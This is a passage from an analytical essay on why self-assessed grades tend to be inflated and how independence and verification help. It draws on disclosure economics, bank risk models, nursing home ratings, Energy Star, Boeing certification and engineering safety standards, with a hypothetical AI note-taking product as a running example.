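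Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets a similar result for a salesman who can hide any of his data but not falsify them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes that the missing data are very bad, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Without those conditions, the salesman may show only the most favourable data.

A grade is therefore much harder to check than the evidence for it. Grossman contrasts a doctor who states a medical school and a number of malpractice suits, facts that patients can look up, with one who claims to be the world's best ulcer doctor, which is too vague to check. The grade "Tested" is closer to the second claim. Suppose Wardnote's supplier instead published its results for all 400 notes, how it chose them, and which kinds of patients they covered. A clinic could count the errors, repeat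 the comparison on 50 of its own notes, and notice that no patient in the sample had a strong accent. It would then count that gap against the supplier, whereas a one-word grade would not reveal that anything was missing.

Real buyers are less suspicious than the ones in these models. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. A hospital that buys a note-taking system once every five years gets very little feedback. An explicit entry for missing evidence, like the "absent" in Hsu and colleagues' profiles, would help such a buyer.

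Buyers can also infer less from silence when the supplier may not know the answer. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but a clinic can't be sure that Wardnote's supplier has ever tested the system on strong accents. A supplier with a bad result can therefore stay silent and look like one that never ran the test. This gives suppliers a reason to avoid tests they might fail.

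### The price of a false grade

Let *G* be what a supplier gains from a false grade, *p* the chance that someone detects it, and *L* what the supplier then loses in fines, refunds and future sales. Ignoring any dislike of risk, over-grading pays when:

*G* > *p* × *L*

If over-grading gains a company $2 million and being caught loses it $10 million, the chance of detection must reach 20% before over-grading stops being profitable. If the chance of detection is only 5%, the loss would have to be $40 million. A start-up with only $15 million can't lose that much. Its expected loss is at most 5% of $15 million, or $750,000, which is less than the $2 million gain, however large the fine. For small companies, more frequent checks will therefore often deter over-grading better than heavier fines.

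The gain also depends on how many other suppliers are over-grading. If buyers pay the 100 suppliers in proportion to buyers' confidence in the claims, the top tier is worth $2 million to a supplier when every claim to it is true. A supplier that over-grades has a 10% chance of being caught, which would cost it $10 million, so its expected loss is $1 million. If 30 of the 60 undeserving suppliers claim the top tier, 57% of claims are true and the gain is $1.14 million. That exceeds the expected loss, so more will join them. If all 60 claimed it, the gain would fall to $800,000 and some would drop out. The market settles when 40 of the 60 claim it, because half of all claims are then true and the gain equals the expected loss of $1 million.

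The honest suppliers now get $1 million for evidence that should have earned them $2 million. Every undeserving supplier would claim the top tier if the chance of detection were below 8%, and none would gain by it at 20%. So a moderately dishonest market can be quite stable, and buyers' distrust alone won't make suppliers honest.

### Firms that report their own risk

Economists have studied this problem in detail for banks. Regulators require banks to hold capital, meaning their own funds, to absorb losses, and they let some banks estimate their risk with their own models. A bank that reports a lower estimate can hold less capital, which saves it money. According to *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021), all banks would report the lowest possible risk if there were no penalties.

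In Sizova's model, a bank pays a penalty only if its investment fails, and the penalty is larger if the bank reported a low risk. The regulator doesn't need to discover the true risk, because a riskier bank is more likely to fail and pay the penalty. As a simplified example, suppose a low report saves a bank $1 million, but failing after one costs an extra $20 million. A bank with a 10% chance of failure expects to pay $2 million in extra penalties if it reports low, which is more than it saves, so it truthfully reports high. A bank with a 2% chance expects to pay only $400,000, so it reports low, which is also accurate. Any penalty between $10 million and $50 million leads both banks to report accurately. Below that range both report low, and above it even the safe bank reports high. Sizova concludes that the actual penalties were too weak.

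*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) also finds that penalties work well, in this case for losses that would have been very unlikely if the bank's own model were right. But they can fail for rare, extreme losses. Two models may agree about ordinary years and differ only about a catastrophe, and by the time the catastrophe shows that a bank's model was too optimistic, the bank is bankrupt and can't pay the penalty. Wardnote's supplier is in a similar position on data security. A breach that exposed every patient's records would probably put the company out of business, so the threat of a fine afterwards gives it little extra reason to grade its security evidence honestly.

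Colliard considers several remedies. A regulator could promise to rescue troubled banks that had reported cautiously but not those that had reported low risk. It could also set capital requirements high enough that every bank would still have something to lose. If the regulator can't penalize banks, the best policy is to make the capital requirement depend less on what the bank reports. The equivalent for an evidence tier would be to reward the top grade less, which reduces *G* instead of raising *p* or *L*.

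*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) shows how a regulator's demand to see all of a bank's tests can backfire. In its example, a bank considers investing $1 in a project that faces four equally likely situations. On average, the project loses $0.80 in one situation, loses $0.20 in two and gains $0.60 in the last. A rough test can detect only the worst situation, while an exact test identifies all four. The regulator wants the bank to invest only in the situation with a gain. The bank's owners also want it to invest in one of the situations with a $0.20 loss, because the bank's creditors would bear much of the loss.

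If the regulator sees every test, the bank runs only the rough one. That test rules out the worst of the four situations, which is enough to get the project approved in the other three, and the project's expected value is $0.05. If the bank may keep the exact test private, it runs both and uses the exact one to avoid one of the losing investments, which raises the value to $0.10. The value is highest, at $0.15, when the bank runs the exact test and the regulator sees it, and in the example a bank with less debt chooses to do this. Requiring a firm to disclose every result can therefore lead it to run fewer tests. The regulator in this model can't dictate which tests the bank runs, and a scheme that can name the required tests in advance avoids much of the problem.

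### Over-grading by honest people

Over-grading can also be unconscious. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that deliberate corruption is probably the exception among professionals and that unconscious bias is far more common. People with a stake in a conclusion focus on the evidence for it and examine the evidence against it more critically. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, so a manager may approve a colleague's "Verified" grade that the manager would never have proposed.

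Small concessions can also build on each other. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would raise awkward questions about the first decision. By the fourth year, auditor and client are actively hiding their past practices, although nobody set out to do so.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set aside bias from a conflict of interest when it pays to be accurate. In one experiment, 112 people in groups of four played a company's buyer, its seller and an adviser to each. Afterwards, each adviser gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value and earned a bonus if it was close to the value set by neutral experts, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on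 average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The sellers' advisers believed their role had raised their estimates by only about $0.9 million.

Advisers on a fixed fee were biased too. Tying their pay to the sale price or to future business made no significant difference, though an experiment with only 56 advisers could have missed an effect. In another experiment, professional auditors judging difficult accounting cases approved 29% of the accounts when told to imagine that the company had hired them, and 21% when told to imagine that an outside investor had. The gap is modest, but these auditors had reason to be careful, because they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

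Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from such findings. The critic Nelson wanted to trust the auditing profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. For evidence tiers, the experiments at least make it unsafe to assume that a sincere grader is accurate.

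The deterrence condition is limited when a supplier sincerely believes in its grade. Such a supplier thinks there is nothing to detect, so it takes *p* to be zero, which makes *p* × *L* zero however large the fine. Heavier penalties may persuade a company to set up better procedures, but they don't directly correct a judgement the grader already believes is correct. Someone with no stake in the result has to make that judgement, or a rule has to replace it.

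Selective testing can inflate a grade even if the supplier reads each result accurately. Suppose Wardnote puts a phantom medicine in 0.5% of its notes. A random sample of 400 notes will contain no such error about 13% of the time, since 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. If the supplier runs five such tests and finds a believable excuse to discard each bad result, such as a faulty microphone or an unusual clinic, it has a roughly even chance of getting at least one clean test to publish. Every number on its safety page would be true, but readers would not know about the other four tests unless the supplier had to announce each test before running it.

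A team that forgets about accents when testing may also forget about them when grading, so its grade can be too high even if it never chose between results. A second reviewer from the same team may well have the same blind spot.

### When self-assessment works

The case for self-assessment is still strong. The people who built a system usually know best where it breaks. Leitner and Yilmaz note that banks have good reason to build accurate models for their own investment decisions, and regulators would like to use that knowledge. Self-assessment is also fast. Wardnote's supplier can retest its system on the night it changes the underlying model, while an outside laboratory might take weeks. And it is cheap enough to cover thousands of minor claims that no outsider would examine.

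Self-reporting can also save money on enforcement, because an authority doesn't have to spend anything on detecting violations that companies report themselves (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*). The companies also face less risk, because they exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one. For example, a company with a 20% chance of a $10 million fine should be willing to report itself and pay slightly less than $2 million. An assurance scheme could copy this by penalizing a supplier much less for lowering its own grade than for a false grade that an outsider uncovers.

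Reputation can keep a supplier honest without any authority to enforce honesty. The best-known version of this argument is in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981). As *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises it, sellers keep quality high to protect the profits they expect from future prices above their costs. Suppose a good name is worth $5 million in future profits to Wardnote's supplier, and a false grade would bring in $2 million now. If buyers are certain to find out, the supplier makes more money by being honest. If the chance is only 30%, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the false grade is more profitable. Reputation is part of *L*, so its effect still depends on detection. It also does little to restrain a company that is about to run out of money or sell itself.

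The supplier can also accept liability. In Grossman's model, when quality is hard to describe or verify, the seller offers a warranty against something buyers can easily observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers then suspect the worst of a seller that offers less than a full warranty. Wardnote's supplier could promise a clinic $5,000 for every phantom medicine. For a clinic with 2,000 notes a month, an error rate of 0.05% would cost the supplier $5,000 a month, and a rate of 0.75% would cost it $75,000. The clinic would learn much more from that promise than from the word "tested". But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, and a clinic's noisy rooms can cause errors too. The supplier will want to exclude errors caused by noise, and each exclusion gives it back some discretion.

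Self-assessment is most likely to work when the supplier fixes the criteria before seeing the results and publishes its evidence in a form others can check. Someone also has to repeat enough of the checks, and the financial penalty for a false grade has to be larger than the gain from it and within the supplier's ability to pay. If the main worry is unconscious bias, even a large penalty can't replace the repeat checks.

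Wardnote's three claims meet these conditions to different degrees. A clinic can check the claim about phantom medicines by comparing 100 notes with their recordings. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the clinic has a 39% chance of finding at least one error, well above the 20% needed when a false grade gains $2 million and costs $10 million. Self-assessment could therefore work for this claim. The claim that the supplier deletes recordings within 24 hours needs an outsider with access, because the clinic can't see the supplier's servers and a forgotten copy might never be found. A clinic with many patients who have strong accents could test the claim about accents itself, but a clinic with few would need to pool its results with others.

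## What happened where firms rated themselves

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for outside audits partly by pointing to the mixed results of companies in many industries that assessed themselves. That history is hard to interpret because showing that a grade was too high requires a second measurement of the same thing, which most self-grading schemes don't produce. Even with a second measurement, the gap between the two doesn't show why the grade was wrong. A bank with a poor risk model can be as far off as a bank with a good model and a reason to skew the result.

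Honest errors should be about equally common however much a high grade is worth, but biased grades should cluster where the gain is largest, whether or not the grader is aware of the bias. Awareness is harder to establish, but a grader's other actions sometimes reveal it, such as charging a high price for a risk it has reported as small.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Under the older capital rules, a bank had to put up €8 of its own funds for an unsecured €100 loan to a company, however safe the company was. Basel II, a set of international rules that took effect in Germany in 2007, let a bank use its own models instead. The bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a fixed formula converts the estimate into a capital requirement. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) report that for a typical €100 loan,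 an estimate of 0.38% means €5.19 of capital and an estimate of 0.54% means €6.09. Two honest analysts could easily disagree by that much about a company, so a bank has room to choose the lower estimate.

German supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set capital requirements, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data applied, mostly very large ones, because the required risk-management system was expensive.

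Supervisors couldn't examine every model at once, so the banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its estimate and others whose requirement did not, and it reported estimates for both. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups from 2008 to 2012:

| Loans at the 45 banks | Average predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
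|---|---|---|
| The estimate set the capital requirement | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| The estimate did not yet set it | 2.6% | 2.2% |

The banks' estimates were too optimistic by about 0.8 percentage points where they affected capital, and slightly too pessimistic where they didn't. That average comes from the 2021 text, which was revised before journal publication in 2022. It lies within the range of 0.5 to 1 percentage points that Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) reported in an earlier version with the same title. The yearly gap varied more, from 1.5 points in 2008 to 0.3 in 2010. In 2008, the same banks' estimates for their other loans were nearly right, even though those loans went through the same financial crisis, and a crisis would make almost any model based on past defaults look optimistic.

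The two groups might still contain different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement and the other's did not. Both banks estimated the same company's chance of defaulting in the next year. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower. Correcting a typical estimate by that much would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

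The understatement was also greatest where it paid best. The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so cutting a low estimate slightly saves more capital than cutting a high one by the same amount. If the loans are sorted into four equal groups by reported risk, the pattern is clear:

| Reported risk | Actual defaults as a multiple of predicted | Capital per €100, using the bank's estimate | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
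|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | About 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more for the unsecured part of these loans, if actual default rates had set the requirement.

Two further findings suggest that banks chose their risk estimates strategically. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower risk than other banks did for the same company in the same year. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which would be odd if they believed their own estimates. The interest finding is weaker because Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

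Default estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when a portfolio moved to the new rules, so the banks don't seem to have rewritten old numbers. But estimates for loans granted in the year after the reform underpredicted defaults by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more than estimates for loans granted in the year before. One possible explanation is that loan officers withheld soft information. An officer who doubts a company's management can leave those doubts out of the model's inputs without changing the approved model.

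Behn and colleagues discuss an innocent explanation, the winner's curse, and don't accuse the banks of fraud, but the interest rates the banks charged count against that explanation. Suppose a company's true default risk is 2%, and three banks estimate it at 1%, 2% and 3%. The bank with the lowest estimate offers the best terms and makes the loan, so the official records contain only the 1%. Over thousands of loans, this would make reported risk too low even if every bank was sincere. However, a bank that wins loans because its risk estimates are too low should charge less interest, and these banks charged more.

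The study also shows how a model can pass inspection and still give grades that are too high. The approved models were better than the others at telling which companies would default. They ranked borrowers well but understated their risk. Supervisors examined hundreds of models one at a time, each with few defaults to judge it by, and did not see the interest rates that later helped the researchers.

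### Do other banking data agree?

US banks often share a large loan, called a syndicated loan, and supervisors collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's risk. In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared these estimates from 15 banks for 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same borrower at the same time. Their estimates of the probability of default were up to one percentage point lower, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third.

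The link between low capital and low reported risk remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because some banks are more optimistic by temperament. The low-capital banks' risk estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, so the people setting those rates may have known something that the risk reports left out. The deterrence condition was weak here, because the rules set no specific penalty for a poor model.

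Unlike the German study, this one compares each bank with the median bank in the same loan, not with later defaults. It can therefore show that banks disagreed in a self-serving way, but not which of them was right. Supervisors also had not approved all of the models. Some banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital requirements.

The two studies also conflict on which borrowers' estimates were most affected. The German banks understated risk most for the safest borrowers. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the published version of the American study, finds that low capital had a stronger effect on estimates for risky borrowers. Both teams explain their result by the shape of the capital formula. The American team argues that a bank has to cut a high estimate further to get the same capital relief. Because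 the formula can be used to explain both patterns, it is weak evidence for either explanation, so the link between scarce capital and understated risk deserves more weight.

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) found the same link among 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After supervisors approved a bank's models, its reported risk fell by the equivalent of a 0.64 percentage point rise in its capital ratio. The fall alone proves little, because the designers of Basel II deliberately set slightly lower requirements for banks that paid to build models. But the fall was larger at weakly capitalised banks, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where supervisors had many banks with approved models to watch.

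Mariathasan and Merrouche also looked at banks that later failed. Reported risk rose before failure among those that had not adopted their own models, but fell among weakly capitalised banks that had. The study uses whole balance sheets, so it can't rule out every change in what the banks owned as an explanation, but a bank reporting honestly should not show falling risk as it approaches failure.

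The banking evidence is the best available on strategic reporting because three different research designs find that banks reported less risk when they needed the capital more. It can't establish how much of this was deliberate. Regulators have since reduced banks' discretion through rules agreed internationally in 2017, which set a minimum for default estimates and limit how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement below the standard one. This resembles Colliard's advice to make the requirement depend less on the bank's report when penalties don't work.

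### Nursing homes and their missing nurses

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main federal health programmes in the United States, publicly grades nursing homes from one to five stars. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) explains how the scale worked. Government-certified inspectors visited each home about once a year, and their findings set a starting grade. The home then reported its own staffing levels and measures of residents' health. Five stars in either category could add a star to the total, while one star in either could remove one. A home that received three stars from the inspectors could therefore reach five through its self-reported figures.

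Han and colleagues studied 1,219 homes in California from 2009 to 2013. They counted 125 that rose from three stars to five in this way, and four that fell from five to three. Five-star homes made an average profit of $16.88 per resident per day, compared with $10.44 for three-star homes. For a home with 100 residents, that is a difference of about $235,000 a year, though the extra stars may not have caused all of it.

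Over those five years, the share of homes with four or five stars overall grew from 35% to 55%, while the inspectors' grades barely moved. This difference doesn't by itself show that the homes were inflating their figures, because the inspection grades would stay the same even if every home improved. CMS bases them on a home's rank within its state (*Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings*), and only the top 10% in each state can get five stars (Chief Healthcare Executive, *In reality, many of them are not really providing five-star services*).

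Han and colleagues found that homes with more to gain financially were more likely to add stars through their own reports, but this test is also weaker than it appears. They measured the gain as the extra profit at the highest grade a home could still reach. A home with five inspection stars has nothing to gain because it can't rise any further, whereas a home with three has the most to gain and room for two more stars. Some association would therefore appear even if every home reported honestly.

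The comparisons with outside information are more persuasive. Within the same year, the correlation between the inspectors' grades and the homes' own reports was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Inspectors and staffing reports measure different things, so nobody should expect a perfect correlation. But Han and colleagues also examined residents' complaints, and found that homes with the same overall grade differed significantly in quality. Homes with the same inspection grade did not, even when their own reports had given them different overall grades. Families could therefore learn little about the care from the stars that homes earned by self-reporting.

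The number of homes that cheated is much less certain. Han and colleagues used a statistical model to flag likely inflators, which made up about 6% of a suspect group, not of all homes. Chief Healthcare Executive, covering the later journal article, applied figures of 6% to 8.5% to all the facilities studied. The model flags unusual reports, and no investigator visited the flagged homes to count the nurses.

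Payroll records provided a better check on staffing. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* reports that homes have had to submit daily staffing data from their payrolls since 2017. Researchers from Harvard and Vanderbilt compared these data with the older reports for 15,399 homes. The trade publication McKnight's reported in *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* that 70% of the homes had claimed more staff under the old system than their payrolls showed. If the errors were random, roughly half of the homes would have reported too many staff and half too few. The discrepancy was largest at for-profit homes, which fits a financial motive.

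Not all of the overstatement was false reporting. The old reports covered only a short period around the yearly inspection, when homes had unusually many staff on duty, as David Grabowski, one of the researchers, pointed out in VUMC News' *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). A manager could call in extra nurses for inspection week, count them correctly, and still report more staff than the home usually had. The comparison can't separate homes that did this from homes that miscounted, but both gave families too favourable a picture.

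Payroll data also revealed a staffing pattern that a yearly snapshot had missed. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that staffing was about 17% lower at weekends than on weekdays, and 38% lower for registered nurses. The homes still supply the data themselves, and the health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, calls them self-reported. But the data now come from records that homes keep to pay their workers, so a home that invents a nurse must also invent wages for that nurse, and an auditor can look for both. The person who reports the numbers has the same incentive as before, but false numbers are harder to report.

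The nursing home data offer good evidence of selective reporting and suggestive evidence of deliberate falsehood. The payroll comparison deserves more weight than the star statistics because it covers nearly the whole country and uses two measurements of the same quantity.

### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Banks and nursing homes had supervisors and inspectors, but from 1992 to 2010 a manufacturer could get most products onto the Energy Star list of efficient appliances by testing them itself and sending in the results. The government verified the performance of only selected models, according to Energy Star's *December 2nd General CB Training Presentation*.

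The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested what the Energy Star list would accept. Its staff set up four fake companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended (GAO, *Energy Star Program*, 2010).

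Energy Star approved an alarm clock that ran on petrol and was the size of a small generator. Officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description, because an automated system checked the efficiency figures and those looked plausible. A computer monitor got its label within 30 minutes. Energy Star also approved a room air cleaner that another fake company's website illustrated with a photograph of a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. When a dehumidifier seemed implausibly efficient, an official emailed to ask whether the figure was right. The investigators replied that it was, and Energy Star approved the product.

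Only four of the 20 products needed any confirmation from a third party. Officials rejected two of them, a ventilating fan and a light bulb, after following up on the required outside verification and finding none. For the air cleaner, they accepted the applicant's word that it met an outside laboratory's safety standard. The fourth product got no answer. The requirement for independent evidence therefore worked only when an official contacted the independent party instead of asking the applicant.

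This experiment showed that the checks would have made it easy for manufacturers to lie. It is sometimes taken as proof that they did, but GAO staff made all the false claims in it. It also didn't cover products already on sale, for which officials relied on some retesting and on manufacturers testing their rivals' appliances. Those controls did find problems. Complaints from competitors led to a dispute over how LG had tested some of its refrigerators, and the Energy Department ordered the company to remove the label from several. In another case, Haier concluded that a faulty part might have made four freezer models use more electricity than it had reported, which would mean the label was wrong because of a manufacturing error.

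The programme also relied on the threat of prosecution. Some of its forms warned applicants that false statements to the government were a crime, but cited the wrong part of the US legal code, and others had no warning. The label had commercial value, since two of the fake companies received enquiries from genuine businesses that wanted to buy their products.

Since 2011, Energy Star has required a recognised laboratory to test each product and an independent certifier to approve the results before the product can carry the label. The Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) adds that certifiers must also retest a share of the products every year, at the manufacturers' expense. Energy Star reports that certifiers retested more than 1,200 products in 2023 and 74 lost the label, a compliance rate of 94%.

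That figure isn't a reliable estimate for all labelled products, because not all the retested products were chosen at random. ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities* lets the Environmental Protection Agency nominate up to half of them, and the certifier picks the rest at random. The agency can nominate products because of earlier failures, so its choices may well be worse than average. If it nominated half of 1,200 products and those failed twice as often as the random ones, 74 failures would mean a failure rate of about 8% among the nominated products and 4% among the random ones. There is no comparable rate from before 2011, so the 94% doesn't show how much the outside certifiers improved compliance, though they did close the gap that let the alarm clock get the label.

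Certification can't keep the standard up to date. The government plans to move the programme from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to the Energy Department by July 2027, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the EPA has not worked on updating its specifications since early 2025. If ordinary appliances keep improving while the criteria stay the same, a product can pass every test honestly and be no better than an ordinary one.

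### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Aircraft certification works differently, because the regulator keeps the authority to approve a design but lets the manufacturer's staff do part of the work. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than almost anyone in government, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough specialists to check every component. The FAA therefore authorised selected Boeing employees to decide, on its behalf, whether parts of a design met the safety rules. Boeing still paid these employees and managed their careers.

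The 737 MAX included new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

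The admission concerns what company staff told the FAA officials deciding on pilot training, not the judgements that the authorised employees made on the FAA's behalf. The disaster therefore doesn't show by itself that those employees graded more leniently than government engineers would have. Showing that would require both groups to judge the same design questions, a comparison that the German data allowed for banks. The share of tasks that the FAA delegated doesn't measure the danger either, because one task may concern a cabin label and another the flight controls. The case is stronger evidence that a regulator can't check a judgement when the company controls the information behind it.

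Congress changed the law in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act for it, and companies face penalties for interfering with those employees' work. The reform kept delegation but tried to make the delegates more independent. That approach makes more sense if the main problem was pressure than if it was missing information, so the law also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems of this kind.

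### Goods that still rely on the maker's word

A kettle sold in the European Union carries a CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets EU safety rules. For many lower-risk goods, the maker assesses the product, keeps a technical file and signs the declaration without needing outside approval. Riskier goods, such as many medical devices, must also be assessed by an outside body.

The kettle's maker is in a different position from a bank with a favourable risk model. National authorities can ask for the technical file, buy a kettle and test it, and order the whole range off the market. Customers with burns can sue. A dangerous kettle also tends to get noticed, because thousands of people use it every day and some complain. In terms of the deterrence condition, detection is fairly likely and an established company has plenty to lose. The arrangement is much weaker against an online seller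 that closes after one season and reopens under another name. It also works badly for defects that users can't notice, such as a chemical in a toy that causes harm years later.

It is hard to establish how often CE declarations are true, because authorities with small budgets sensibly test the products they already suspect. Suppose that 3% of kettles are unsafe. An authority that tests 50 kettles after complaints might find 20 unsafe ones and report a failure rate of 40%, which would greatly overstate the share of unsafe kettles on the market. A low failure rate can also mislead, if inspectors only read the paperwork or look for the CE mark. To learn how reliable the declarations are, an authority would have to buy kettles at random, including from online sellers, and test them for the hazards the rules cover.

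## Degrees of independence, and auditors paid by the firms they audit

Energy Star now relies on outside certifiers, but manufacturers pay for the yearly retests. An outside assessor can still depend on the company whose product it assesses, and the label "third-party" doesn't show how much.

### The parts of independence

Suppose Wardnote's supplier hires a laboratory to check its claim that notes never contain a phantom medicine. The laboratory's independence has six parts:

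| Question | Risk for the clinic that reads the result |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The supplier can pick a lenient laboratory and drop a strict one |
| Who pays? | The laboratory may soften its findings to keep a customer |
| Who sets the scope? | The supplier can leave out noisy wards |
| Who controls access? | The supplier can hand over its best recordings, or refuse access next time |
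| Who may publish? | The supplier can keep a bad report in a drawer |
| Did the assessor help build the system? | A laboratory that advised on the design would be grading its own advice |

A supplier that controls hiring, payment or access can penalise the laboratory for an unfavourable finding. If it controls scope or publication, it can hide the finding without putting any pressure on the laboratory. An assessor who helped build the system may overlook its faults even if the supplier never interferes.

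Fixing one part of an auditor's independence can leave the others unchanged. For instance, a charity could pay the laboratory's whole bill, but the clinic would still learn little if the supplier could veto publication.

### Rigour is a separate matter

Wardnote's own engineers could compare 10,000 notes with the recordings, word by word, in a rigorous assessment with almost no independence. A professor with no ties to the company could spend an afternoon reading its safety page, but that would not be a rigorous assessment. The engineers' work would probably reveal more about the system, if readers could trust them to report it fully.

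A scale that combines thoroughness and independence can hide the difference between them. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, for example, a bank can't get past Level 2 however thorough its own tests are, because Level 3 requires an independent assessor. Srivastava's R-BED avoids this problem by recording independence separately.

### How engineering standards grade independence

IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, requires more independence as the stakes rise. Its weakest category is an independent person, someone who is not responsible for the work under assessment. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation also has separate management and resources. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from an automation company, quotes the standard's 2010 table for safety systems. In plain words, the minimum requirements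 are:

| Target level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person, or independent department in harder cases |
| SIL 3 | Independent department, or independent organisation in harder cases |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation |

A case is harder if, for example, the design is complex or new, or the developers have little experience with similar designs. The overflow valve at the chemical plant had a SIL 2 target, so a colleague from another project might be able to assess it, but a SIL 3 target would require a more independent assessor.

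Even an independent organisation can belong to the same company as the developers. Omron, another automation company, points to a note in the standard that lets a company use its own specialists if their management and resources are separate from the developers'. But a small company where everyone worked on the valve may have to hire an outsider just to find an independent person.

Outside assessors can also lack independence. Intertek (2026), a testing company, offers both reviews that find gaps during a project and independent assessments for SIL 3 and above. A team that did both on one project would partly be judging whether its own advice had worked.

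DO-178C, the main standard for software in aircraft, applies independence to individual tasks. A separate safety assessment first assigns the software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives developers must meet and how many they must meet "with independence". For a verification task, this generally means that someone other than the item's developer does the checking. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a company that sells testing tools, gives these figures:

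| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

Another common count of the objectives with independence is 30, 18, 5 and 2, which is three lower at every level. Both counts rise by 13 from Level C to Level B, which matches the 13 requirements that Holloway and Graydon (2018) identified in *Explicate ’78*, an analysis for the US aviation regulator. Only one of the 13 is among the seven objectives that are new at Level B. The other 12 are checks that Level C already requires, such as whether the source code complies with the detailed requirements, but at Level B somebody else has to do them.

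EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, advises in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* that applicants who use the standard should satisfy all the objectives for their software's level.

The standard is weaker evidence that these are the right tasks to separate. Holloway and Graydon report that the experts who wrote it largely agreed on which objectives were necessary, but not on the reasons, and still less on why an objective belonged to a particular level. The numbers therefore come from professional consensus, not from data on how many faults a second person catches.

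Both standards mainly address the risk that people will miss faults in their own work. An engineer from another department can look at the work afresh but is paid by the same employer, as were the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator. Hiring an outside firm replaces that employment relationship with a commercial one.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from Enron in 2000 for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen had also taken over internal audit work at Enron, so it was partly checking its own work.

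In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They thought its fees could grow to $100 million a year, and they kept Enron. Soon afterwards, Andersen stopped one of its accounting experts, Carl Bass, from advising on Enron's accounts after Enron complained about his objections.

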